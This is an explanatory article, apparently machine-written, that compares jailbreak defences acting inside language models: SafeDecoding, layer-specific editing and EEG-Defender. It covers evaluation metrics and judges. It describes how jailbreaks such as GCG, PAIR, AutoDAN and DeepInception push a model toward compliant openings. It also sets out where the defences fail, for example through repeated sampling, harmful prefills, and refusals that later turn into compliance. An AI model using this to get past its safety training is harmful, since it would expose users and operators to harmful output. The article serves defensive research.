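# Jailbreak defences that act inside a language model: safe decoding, layer editing and early exit compared

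## What it means for a defence to act inside the model

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Companies that offer such a model as a chatbot train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer one of those requests anyway. In a survey of work from 2022 to August 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 116 distinct jailbreak attacks and 63 defences.

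Mainstream defences work on text, according to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They screen or rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model, or check the answer before it reaches the user. A smaller group acts on the model's computation between prompt and answer. SafeDecoding raises the probability of a refusal in the first words of the answer. Layer-specific editing changes the weights of a few chosen layers. EEG-Defender ends the computation with a refusal when the early layers show signs of a harmful prompt. All three date from 2024, and their inventors tested them on open models of about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by 2026 standards, so the original figures are mainly of historical interest.

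### From prompt to token

When a language model is given the prompt "Name a bird that cannot fly", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. There are 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open chat models that appear often in this literature. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector and passes the result on. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states, and they differ from prompt to prompt. The weights, which are the numbers that determine what a layer does to the vectors, stay the same after training. Changing the weights therefore affects every later conversation, while changing a hidden state affects only the answer in progress.

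After the last layer, the hidden state of the final token decides what can come next. Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, write the step as

p(next token) = softmax(W·e)

where e is that hidden state and W is a matrix that turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises the constant 2.718… to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Penguin", "Ostrich" and "Sorry", with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. This is the next-token distribution.

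Decoding selects the next token from the model's probability distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The model adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and repeats the whole computation until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

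Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for every later token, so the opening of an answer strongly affects the rest. The model will usually go on to refuse if its answer starts with "Sorry" and to comply if it starts with "Sure".

### What a jailbreak does to the distribution

A bookshop might use an AI assistant that its developers trained never to give away the ending of a novel. A customer who asks for the ending gets an apology. Another customer asks for a short scene in which two retired librarians reminisce about the last chapter, and adds that both of them begin every sentence with "Of course". This is the same request, but if the new wording makes "Of course" more likely than "Sorry" at the start of the reply, greedy decoding will pick it, and the most likely continuation will then be the ending.

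*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the attacker's problem as finding the prompt that maximises the probability of a response serving the attacker's goal. That probability is the product of the next-token probabilities along the response. In a successfully attacked Vicuna model, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "Sorry" and other usual openings of a refusal were still among the most probable tokens.

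Refusing a plainly harmful request and withstanding a jailbreak are different abilities, even in recent models. Mia and colleagues tested an agent built on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with no added defence. It gave harmful help in 3.67% of cases when the harmful prompts were plain. On a different set of harmful requests, jailbreaks succeeded in 34% of cases on average across nine methods.

Four attacks turn up again and again in the tests:

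- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a suffix, usually unreadable, that a program has optimised with the help of a model's gradients.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly in the light of the target's replies.
- AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates.
- DeepInception wraps the request in fiction, with stories nested inside stories.

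Testers use several kinds of attack because a defence that works very well against one may do nothing against another. When Xu and colleagues tested a filter that rejects improbable-looking text on Vicuna, it cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 0% but left AutoDAN's unchanged at 88%.

Most of these tests also use fixed attacks, which are prepared without regard to the defence. Adaptive attacks, which are tuned against the defence being tested, are a much harder test. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) ran 19 attacks and 15 defences through one common set-up. They acknowledge that they selected their attacks using undefended models and may have missed ones that target a specific defence.

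### Where a defence can take hold

A defender can intervene at five points. Before the model runs, a filter can reject the prompt or a program can reword it. The developer can change the weights before any conversation begins. While the layers run, extra code can read the hidden states or alter them, for example by adding a vector, which is called steering. After the model computes the next-token distribution, a modified decoding procedure can favour some tokens over others. Finally, a second model can check the finished text and withhold it.

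A defence acts inside the model if it reads or changes the computation that turns a prompt into text. It can act on the weights, the hidden states or the choice of tokens. Defences that handle only the prompt or only the finished answer act outside the model.

Researchers don't agree on where to draw the boundary between defences inside and outside the model. Luo and Han divide defences into six stages, one of which, "inference", covers intervention within the running model. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), sort protective checks by whether they run before, during or after the model's computation. Zhao and colleagues use only two categories, "prompt-based" and "decoding-based". The same defence can therefore be classified in very different ways. SmoothLLM, which sends many slightly garbled copies of a prompt to the model and compares the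 answers, is decoding-based for Zhao and colleagues, input modification for Luo and Han, and post-processing for Wang and colleagues. Under the definition above, it acts outside the model because it handles only the input and output text.

Some defences, such as EEG-Defender, are harder to fit to the definition. EEG-Defender reads the hidden states of the early and middle layers, then either stops the model and refuses or lets it continue unchanged. Wang and colleagues class it as a guardrail, which they describe as an external mechanism. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which follows their scheme, likewise defines guardrails as blocking unsafe interactions without modifying the target model, but it includes a type that uses the model's hidden representations or gradients. If "inside" required changing the computation, EEG-Defender would count as a prompt filter that reads hidden states.

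A classifier that only reads the served model's hidden states can reasonably be counted as acting inside the model, for two reasons. It cannot run without access to those states, and an attacker has to alter them to get past it, since the classifier does not examine the wording directly. Llama Guard, by contrast, is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It uses its own hidden states, so an operator could replace the chatbot without changing Llama Guard.

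A fine-tuned model with no extra components at run time raises the opposite difficulty. Layer-specific editing produces weights that run on ordinary software, with no visible defence in operation. Mia and colleagues therefore classify it as safety training, while Zhao and colleagues call it decoding-based, which is odd because it doesn't change decoding. The edited model passes the test because its weights are part of the computation between prompt and text. But ordinary safety training passes too, and a category that includes every aligned chatbot is not very useful for comparing defences. It makes sense to treat a model's existing training as the baseline and to count as a defence only what someone adds to it, such as an edit to chosen layers.

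A safety reminder in the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text) changes the hidden states of everything that follows it, but so does every word the user types. If we counted the reminder as a defence inside the model, we would also have to count any rewording of the prompt. Luo and Han classify reminders as input modification, which seems right because the defender edits the text and the model processes it by the same rules as before. Defences outside the model aren't necessarily weaker. On one of the two models that Mia and colleagues tested, a self-reminder ranked first among 16 defences when they gave equal weight to security, usefulness and cost.

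### What the defender must control

A defence that acts inside the model needs access to it, which in practice means that the defender must hold the weights and run the decoding. SafeDecoding needs the next-token probabilities at each step it modifies, and a fine-tuned copy of the model with the same vocabulary. Layer-specific editing needs weights that the defender can overwrite. EEG-Defender leaves the weights unchanged but needs the hidden states from each layer and the ability to stop generation.

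A company that serves its own model has access to the model's internals. A customer who reaches a closed model through an API, which takes in text and returns text, normally doesn't, and can only work on the input and output. Wang and colleagues therefore describe methods that read internal features as largely limited to open models.

These defences also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run them with a plain decoding procedure, without any defence that was part of the decoding code or a monitor on the layers. Decoding controls and monitors therefore protect a model offered as a service, but not one that other people run themselves. Edited weights are part of the published file, but the recipient can edit them again.

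The access requirement has also limited the evidence on these defences. Luo and Han tested defences only at stages that need no access to the weights, so none of their 15 acts inside the model. The *MT-JailBench* software has two slots for a defence, one before the model and one after it. Both efforts are recent and careful, but neither measures the methods compared here. Mia and colleagues, however, included SafeDecoding and several methods based on internal states in their tests.

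### Success, refusal and the ten-prompt test

Nearly every evaluation uses three measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that get a harmful answer, according to a judge. The benign answering rate (BAR) is the share of harmless prompts that still get an answer with the defence switched on. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless prompt, often because it resembles a harmful one. On the same prompts, the over-refusal rate is 100% minus the BAR, provided that both rates treat partial refusals the same way. Mia and colleagues count a partial refusal as a refusal.

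Ten invented prompts show why none of these numbers is enough on its own. Five are jailbreaks, and the other five are harmless requests: a recipe for lentil soup, a birthday poem, the capital of Peru, how to kill a frozen process on a laptop, and how to shoot a portrait in poor light.

| Defence | Jailbreaks that succeed | ASR | Harmless prompts answered | BAR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
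| None | 4 of 5 | 80% | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse everything | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 of 5 | 0% | 100% |
| A selective defence | 1 of 5 | 20% | 4 of 5 | 80% | 20% |

Judged on ASR alone, the program that refuses everything ranks first. The selective defence's measured over-refusal rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used. If the one harmless prompt it refused was the one about the frozen process, a tester who used only the two prompts with violent-sounding verbs would report a rate of 50%, while one who used only the other three would report 0%. XSTest, a common benchmark for over-refusal, consists partly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so its figures are not comparable with a BAR measured on everyday requests.

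Some real defences fall in the middle row. Mia and colleagues report that Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and a method they list as Robust Aligned both cut the ASR to 0% on two models but refused all 250 of XSTest's harmless prompts. The Prompt Guard result needs some caution, because Luo and Han found that Prompt Guard 2, paired with a second filter, rejected only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts. A gap that wide suggests a difference in version or set-up more than a flaw in the idea.

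The undefended baseline also matters for the BAR, because models refuse some harmless prompts even without a defence. Zhao and colleagues tested 300 harmless prompts. Llama 2 answered 94.33% of them without a defence and 60% with a self-reminder, while Vicuna answered 95.67% in both cases.

ASR also depends on how many tries researchers allow the attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because studies usually report the share of harmful goals achieved, and a goal may count as achieved if any one of many attempts works. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A prompt that works one time in a hundred therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

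Luo and Han's figures for plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, show that real models answer more of them when given more tries. Vicuna answered 58% of the requests at least once within 5 tries, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80. For Llama 2, the range was only 4% to 9%. Attack success rates can hardly be compared unless each is reported with its number of tries.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

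The judge is normally one of two kinds of program. A keyword judge searches the answer for stock refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it does not measure whether the answer is harmful. It counts an off-topic answer as a successful attack, and an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

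The other kind is a language model that grades the answer. Xu and colleagues used both, a keyword judge for the ASR and GPT-4 for a harm score from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and their results show that the two can disagree widely. In one test, they attacked Llama 2 with DeepInception while a defence called retokenization split the prompt into unusual tokens. The ASR was 40%, but the average harm score was 1.16. If the scores were whole numbers, at most 16% of the answers scored above 1, so well over half of the "successes" got the lowest harm score.

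Luo and Han dropped keyword judges after pilot runs because they made frequent errors. They then compared four model judges with their own judgements of about 500 answers. The best, from the HarmBench benchmark, agreed with them on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. GPT-4 agreed on 81% and 85%, respectively. Luo and Han picked some of the answers from experiments whose automatic labels looked doubtful, so agreement on ordinary answers may well be higher. This selection may also explain part of the gap between defended and undefended models.

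Such a gap would matter even if the overall accuracy were the same on both sides. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let α be the true share of successful attacks, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The ASR that a tester should expect to see is then

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

A defence that changes how answers begin or how refusals are worded could change a judge's error rates, so a modest fall in ASR with the defence on may be partly due to the judge. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it identifies 90% of successes on the first system and mislabels 30% of failures as successes, the reported ASR is 60%. If those rates are 76% and 16% on the second system, the reported ASR is 46%, which is 14 points lower even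 though attacks succeed equally often on both.

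## Safe decoding: raising the probability of a refusal in the first tokens

SafeDecoding relies on refusals such as "Sorry" staying among the likely openings even when a model is jailbroken. It runs the model alongside a copy fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, and uses the difference between their probabilities to choose the first two tokens of the answer. The original model writes the rest by itself.

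### Making the expert

Xu and colleagues call the second model the expert and train it on at most 72 examples. They start with 36 harmful questions in 18 categories, including fraud, weapons and animal abuse. (The main text of their paper gives 32 questions in 16 categories, but the appendix lists all 18 categories, and its figures match the stated maximum of 72 examples, at two answers per question.) The original model answers each question twice, with sampling random enough to vary the answers. GPT-4 then checks whether each answer explicitly rejects the question, and only the rejections go into the training set.

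The expert therefore learns to refuse in the original model's wording. Xu and colleagues avoided public fine-tuning datasets because these tend to shift the probabilities of the first tokens a lot. The two models would then have quite different lists of likely first tokens, and combining the lists could select a token that is ungrammatical or makes no sense in context.

One of the five test models, Dolphin, is "uncensored", so to get self-written refusals from it, Xu and colleagues had to give it a system prompt telling it to reject every request.

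The fine-tuning method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Fine-tuning took less than a minute per model. The expert keeps the original's vocabulary, so the next step can compare the two models token by token.

### Choosing the first two tokens

At each of the first two steps, both models compute next-token distributions from the same text. The procedure then takes the k most probable tokens from each model and keeps those that appear on both lists, using the smallest k that leaves at least c tokens (5 by default).

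Suppose that a customer of the bookshop described earlier has found a wording that gets the assistant to reveal endings. With invented numbers, the two rankings might look like this:

| Rank | Original model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure (0.70) | I (0.80) |
| 2 | The (0.08) | Sure (0.10) |
| 3 | I (0.05) | Sorry (0.04) |
| 4 | Once (0.04) | As (0.02) |
| 5 | Sorry (0.03) | The (0.01) |
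| 6 | As (0.02) | Unfortunately (0.005) |

The two top-five lists share only four tokens, so k rises to 6, which adds "As" as the fifth shared token. "Once" and "Unfortunately" are excluded because each appears on only one list.

Every token x on the shortlist then gets a score:

score(x) = p(x) + α·(p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α is a weight that Xu and colleagues set to 3. "Sure" scores 0.70 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.70) = −1.10, and "I" scores 0.05 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 2.30. "Sorry" scores 0.06, "As" scores 0.02 and "The" scores −0.13, so the answer begins with "I". The procedure runs once more for the second token, which might be "cannot", and then the original model continues alone from "I cannot".

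A probability can't be negative, so these scores still have to be converted into probabilities. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise them to add up to one. Dividing each of the five scores by their sum, 1.15, would give impossible probabilities, 200% for "I" and −96% for "Sure". Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, restate the method and mention softmax as one way to normalise. Softmax would give "I" about 75% and "Sure" about 2.5%.

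The choice doesn't affect greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used by default, because greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, whether that score is positive or negative. It matters if an operator samples at random. At 2.5% per try, an attacker who sent the same prompt 50 times would have a 72% chance of getting "Sure" as the first token at least once.

When the weight α is 0, the score is the original model's probability, and when α is 1, it is the expert's. At α = 3 the formula becomes 3p′ − 2p, which exaggerates the changes made by fine-tuning. "I" can then score higher than "Sure" even if the expert still gives "Sure" a higher probability. For example, if the expert gave "Sure" 0.45 and "I" only 0.10, their scores would be −0.05 and 0.20. At α = 3, "I" beats "Sure" whenever the expert's margin in favour of "Sure" is less than two-thirds of the original model's margin.

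Xu and colleagues use the procedure only for the first two tokens because using it for the whole answer could make answers too cautious and would mean running two models throughout.

### Attack results on 2023 models

The models in these 2024 tests came out in 2023. Xu and colleagues prepared GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR prompts for each model from 50 harmful requests, and used a ready-made template for DeepInception. They report no attack tuned against SafeDecoding. The table gives attack success rates as measured by their keyword judge. For Vicuna, it also includes two simpler uses of the expert, which either writes the whole answer or classifies the prompt as harmful or not.

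| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SafeDecoding | Vicuna, expert alone | Vicuna, expert as classifier | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 4% | 8% | 30% | 32% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 0% | 8% | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 4% | 18% | 8% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 10% | 0% |

The DeepInception result on Vicuna stands out because none of the six rival defences got that attack's success rate below 88%. The average harm score also fell, from 3.62 to 1.08 on the five-point scale, so the improvement isn't an artefact of the keyword judge. Success rates for two other sets of ready-made jailbreaks fell from 83% to 9% and from 40% to 5%.

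Llama 2 is a less demanding test because it resisted most of the attacks without any added defence. In-context demonstration, another defence, which puts an example of a refusal in the prompt, stopped every attack on Llama 2, including the PAIR prompts that got past SafeDecoding.

Each attack was tested with 50 requests, so 4% is two prompts. The gap between SafeDecoding and the expert alone is small for GCG (two prompts against four) and substantial only for PAIR (two against nine). The stronger reason to prefer SafeDecoding is that the expert alone follows ordinary instructions poorly. It scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of this ability, against 6.70 for plain Vicuna and 6.63 for Vicuna with SafeDecoding.

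### How much the settings matter

Xu and colleagues varied α, m (the number of tokens the procedure controls) and c one at a time on Vicuna. As each setting increased, the attack success rate and the harm score fell, then levelled off from α = 3, m = 2 and c = 7. They conclude that the method is insensitive to its settings above those values. Their default of c = 5 is below that range, so the headline results may slightly understate the protection the method can provide.

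Random sampling weakened the defence slightly. With top-p sampling, attack success rose with p, which Xu and colleagues attribute to harmful tokens being sampled again despite their reduced probability. A token with a negative score could be sampled only if the normalisation gave it a positive probability, as softmax does. But harmful tokens with small positive scores could also be sampled, so the result doesn't show how the software treats negative values.

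The choice of expert may matter more than any of these numbers. To save computation, Wang, Zhu and Cheng paired Llama 2 13B with a fine-tuned TinyLlama expert of only 1.1 billion parameters. They measured usefulness on school mathematics problems and safety on harmful requests for which the attacker had written the first 20 tokens of the answer. A high α severely reduced mathematics performance, while a low α gave too little protection.

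When the expert is a lightly altered copy of the original model, the difference between their token probabilities, p′ − p, mostly reflects the safety training. When the expert is a smaller, weaker model, the difference also reflects its lower ability. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues instead take the difference between two small models, one with safety fine-tuning and one without, which should cancel out much of the gap in ability. *TrajGuard* (2026) lists SafeDecoding first among defences that use a specially trained safety model to reweight tokens.

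A shared expert of the same size seems to cause fewer problems. Xu and colleagues trained one on Vicuna, using answers from several models, then used it with Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. It protected them about as well as their own experts did. On Guanaco, GCG succeeded in 20% of cases with the shared expert and 18% with Guanaco's own. An operator with several related models may therefore need only one expert.

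### Is a refusal always on the shortlist?

Safe decoding works only if refusal tokens remain among the likely tokens during an attack, the expert model refuses when the original model complies, and the first tokens determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal. Some evidence supports each of these assumptions, but each has exceptions.

Xu and colleagues observed that refusals kept a non-zero probability in several models under attack. This alone means little, because softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a non-zero probability. SafeDecoding can choose a refusal only if it ranks high enough to be on the shortlist. Refusals ranked near the top in the Vicuna example mentioned earlier, which came from a GCG attack, and the low attack success rates on Vicuna suggest that this is common.

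Wang, Zhu and Cheng object to the shortlist. If the original model gives refusal tokens a low probability, the intersection excludes them, as it did "Unfortunately" in the bookshop example, and no value of α can bring them back. Their method compares the two models as the answer develops and, when the models disagree a lot, replaces the intersection with the union of both lists.

Because the training data are self-written, the expert learns refusals that the original model is already inclined to produce, and these are more likely to rank well on both lists. But the data also keep the two rankings similar, so the shortlist fills up at a small k and excludes a refusal that the attack has pushed further down. The improvement up to c = 7 is what one would expect if a longer shortlist sometimes includes a refusal that a shorter one misses.

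Dolphin is a hard case for SafeDecoding because it has little tendency to refuse. Even with the defence, it answered 66% of plain harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, down from 90%. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and the average harm score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Some other attacks succeeded much less often against the defended model, with GCG falling from 96% to 24%. However, Xu and colleagues mark only the defended figures for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as coming from prompts made for Llama 2, so the comparison may overstate the defence's effect. They describe SafeDecoding as effective on Dolphin too, which seems generous. It's unclear whether the shortlist or the expert caused the weak results, but the method evidently relies on earlier refusal training.

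### Why the expert resists

The expert was trained only on direct questions, without jailbreaks, yet it refused most jailbreaks when it wrote the whole answer on Vicuna. The classifier test suggests that it had not learned to recognise the harmful requests behind them. When asked whether a prompt was harmful, the same expert let through 70% of AutoDAN attacks and 98% of DeepInception attacks. On Llama 2, the four attack success rates with the classifier were exactly the same as without a defence. Xu and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 often responded to the prompt directly instead of classifying it.

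A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning only on refusals makes the model refuse more of everything. Xu and colleagues report that the expert tends to refuse harmless prompts, and its MT-Bench score supports this. The expert does resist jailbreaks, but partly because it refuses more prompts of every kind.

SafeDecoding's good MT-Bench score is puzzling, because the expert model alone scores about half as much as the original. Xu and colleagues reason that combining the models does no damage because both will respond positively to a harmless prompt, but this is hard to reconcile with the expert's low score. The formula should make the problem worse by amplifying the differences between the models. Suppose the original model gives "The" a probability of 0.90 and "I" 0.02 at the start of an answer about astronomy, while a slightly overcautious expert gives them 0.60 and 0.25. With α = 3, "The"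 scores 0 and "I" scores 0.71, so the answer opens with "I" although both models gave "The" the higher probability.

The method probably stays useful because the original model takes over after two tokens. Many helpful answers begin with "I", so a model that was unlikely to refuse a question about stars can still answer it after that opening. If so, the early handover does more to preserve usefulness than agreement between the two models does.

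The tests of the expert model also used only prompts designed for ordinary models, so they are weaker evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who can tune a prompt against both models at once.

### How much the opening decides

The inventors of GCG proposed that the first tokens determine the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in both directions with 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score for harm.

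They began with base models, which have had no safety training, and supplied the first words of the answer. Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer in 68.6% of cases with no supplied opening, in 14.4% when the answer had to start with "I apologize", and in 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. Even a model with no safety training will mostly continue a refusal once it has started one, presumably because refusals usually continue that way in ordinary text.

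The reverse experiment used the chat version of Llama 2, which has safety training, and started its answers with harmful text. The share of harmful answers rose from almost none to 42.1% with five tokens of this text and 57.0% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the way developers train models to refuse. The probability of a harmful answer is the product of two factors:

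P(answer | prompt) = P(first token | prompt) × P(rest | prompt, first token)

Training can make the product zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at one. Little in the training process then reduces the second factor. People who write example answers don't naturally start a refusal halfway through a harmful reply, and a model that learns to refuse at once rarely produces harmful openings that later training could penalise. Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that aligned models and their base versions assign to tokens in harmful answers, and found large differences at the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that.

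Further training can remove the dependence on the opening, at least partly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests. In half the cases, the training answer started with up to 100 harmful tokens and then switched abruptly to a refusal. After that, a harmful opening of five tokens succeeded in 2.8% of cases, and one of 40 tokens in 4.5%. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. So harmful openings led to harmful answers in this model because of how it had been trained, and needn't do so in general.

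SafeDecoding depends on a model that starts to refuse continuing to refuse. The base-model results support this, but they also show that a model is less likely to keep refusing after a short apology than after a full one. Two tokens may be only "I am" or "As an".

Xu and colleagues found that the model first refused and later complied in 31 of 250 responses. They call such cases rare, although this is about one in eight. Their example is Guanaco's response to a DeepInception prompt for science fiction about planning an assassination. The model apologised that it couldn't write science fiction with more than five characters, but didn't object to the harmful request. It then offered a general overview and began describing the first layer of the plot.

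A keyword judge misses reversals of this kind, so the published attack success rates may be too low. With SafeDecoding, DeepInception's success rate against Guanaco was only 2%, but the average harm score was 2.54. If the scores were whole numbers, at least 38% of the answers scored above the minimum. Vicuna's average of 1.08 on the same attack is too low for it to have had a problem on that scale. Applying SafeDecoding to more than the first two tokens might help with models like Guanaco, but the only test of a larger m was on Vicuna, where it made little difference.

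Qi and colleagues cite SafeDecoding as reflecting their own insight that the early tokens need protection, but they mainly recommend training models to resist at any point in an answer. SafeDecoding doesn't do that, since it leaves the original weights unchanged and stops intervening after the second token. Wang, Zhu and Cheng similarly argue that most aligned models still lack this deeper resistance, even with defences of this type.

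More recent work suggests that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers with a staged version of the same method. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers.

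*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful and harmless cases become easier to tell apart in a model's hidden states as the answer gets longer, if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the hidden states there. A defence confined to the first two tokens can't use that later evidence, so methods such as the one in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) keep checking while the model writes.

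## Layer-specific editing: changing the weights where refusal is decided

Layer-specific editing (LED) changes the original model's weights once, whereas SafeDecoding needs a second model for the start of every answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind EEG-Defender, proposed LED in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*. According to the paper, an aligned model needs a few early layers to refuse plainly harmful requests, and during a jailbreak several late layers favour the harmful answer. LED retrains the early layers, plus a few from the middle, until the late ones favour a refusal.

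### Finding safety layers by removing them

To find the safety layers, Zhao and colleagues start with a model that refuses a plainly harmful request. They delete a run of consecutive layers, so that the output of the layer before the gap goes straight into the layer after it, and repeat the request. They number layers from 0, so layer 31 is the last of 32. A run can start at layer 1 or later and can cover about half the model. If the shortened model gives a harmful answer, each deleted layer gets one point. The layers with the most points over many requests are the safety layers.

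Removing one more layer can change the outcome. Llama 2 7B told a racist joke on request without layers 3 to 5, but when layer 6 was also removed, it began with "Sure" and produced a garbled question instead. Llama 2 13B gave a silly answer about money laundering without layers 4 to 8, and one that counted as harmful when layer 9 was also removed.

GPT-4 judged the answers, and at least one of its judgements looks doubtful. With layers 7 to 11 removed, Llama 2 7B gave instructions for siphoning petrol that began with going to a petrol station to fill up a tank, and GPT-4 classed them as harmful.

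The counting rule is also uncertain. The paper's main text describes lengthening a run only until it produces a harmful answer, but the algorithm in the appendix continues and gives points for longer runs too. The second rule favours layers near the middle of the stack. In a stack of five, the middle layer belongs to nine possible runs and the first layer to only five. The safety layers turned out to be mostly early ones, so this bias can't fully explain the result.

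Removing the safety layers made four models answer a much larger share of 100 AdvBench requests. Almost none of the later layers scored highly. Zhao and colleagues edited the five highest-scoring layers in Mistral 7B (2 to 6) and the three highest-scoring in Llama 2 7B (4 to 6).

### Finding toxic layers by reading them out as words

The next step is to find the layers that favour the harmful answer during a jailbreak. A model normally applies its output matrix only to the final layer's hidden state, but the same matrix can turn any layer's hidden state into a score for every token. These scores show roughly what the model would write next if the computation ended at that layer.

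For each layer, Zhao and colleagues compute a toxic score:

toxic score = value of the toxic token / largest value of any token

The toxic token is the one the complete model produces when the jailbreak succeeds, such as "Sure". In the paper's example, a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, so its toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A layer counts as toxic if its average score is above 0.5, so the layer in the example would qualify even though it ranks the refusal first.

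The appendix again gives a different rule, which selects layers where the value of the strongest refusal token divided by the largest value is below 0.5. In the example, this ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1, so the same layer would not qualify. The two rules agree when the harmful token has a much higher value, but anyone reimplementing LED has to choose between them.

The toxic score also depends on whether the values are probabilities or the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and the paper uses both terms. Adding 1 to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged but would change the example's ratio to 1.4/1.6, or 0.875, so the toxic score has a stable meaning only for probabilities.

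In both Llama 2 and Mistral, several layers near the end had high toxic scores, and Zhao and colleagues chose layers 29 to 31 as targets. They used 500 jailbreak prompts to find these layers, so their conclusion that LED needs no adversarial samples is true only of the training data for the edit.

### Editing early layers to change what late layers favour

For the edit, Zhao and colleagues pair plainly harmful requests with refusals. The requests come from a set of 200 that they took from a 2023 competition on detecting hidden behaviour in models. For each target layer, they read out the hidden state and calculate a loss:

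loss = −log P(refusal | harmful request, hidden state of the target layer)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 4.6 if the refusal has a probability of 1%, and 0.1 if it has a probability of 90%. Training changes the weights of the edited layers to reduce this loss. The edited layers are 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, and 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues include layers 13 to 15, which are not safety layers, to involve more of the model in the defence.

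The weights of the toxic layers stay the same. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to erase all the harmful knowledge in them, since nobody can list every prompt that might bring it out. One of the three targets, layer 31, is the last layer, so its readout is the model's ordinary output. The other two targets are slightly earlier layers, where the refusal must also appear.

The edit uses only plain requests but is meant to stop jailbreaks. A separate analysis in the paper suggests why this could work. Zhao and colleagues altered 50 jailbreak prompts step by step to make a plainly harmful version and a harmless version of each. The hidden states for the jailbreak and the plainly harmful version stayed similar through the middle layers and diverged only in the late ones. If the two are still similar at layer 15, an edit that affects one should affect the other.

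The same analysis also casts some doubt on the idea of early safety layers. In layers 0 to 10, the harmless versions also had hidden states much like the others, so it isn't obvious that layers 2 to 6 distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Hidden states that are similar overall could still differ in a small, consistent way that later layers use.

### Attack results and the comparison with LoRA

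Zhao and colleagues tested the edited models on attacks based on AdvBench requests. One of these attacks, GPTFuzzer, uses a language model to vary human-written jailbreak templates. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same data with LoRA, the method SafeDecoding uses to make its expert. The table shows attack success rates.

| Attack | Mistral, no defence | Mistral, LoRA | Mistral, LED | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, LoRA | Llama 2, LED |
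|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 64.8% | 32.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 100% | 34.2% | 10.9% | 43.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% | 34.6% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 58.8% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% | 39.6% | 13.4% | 23.5% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 71.0% | 13.1% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 0.9% |

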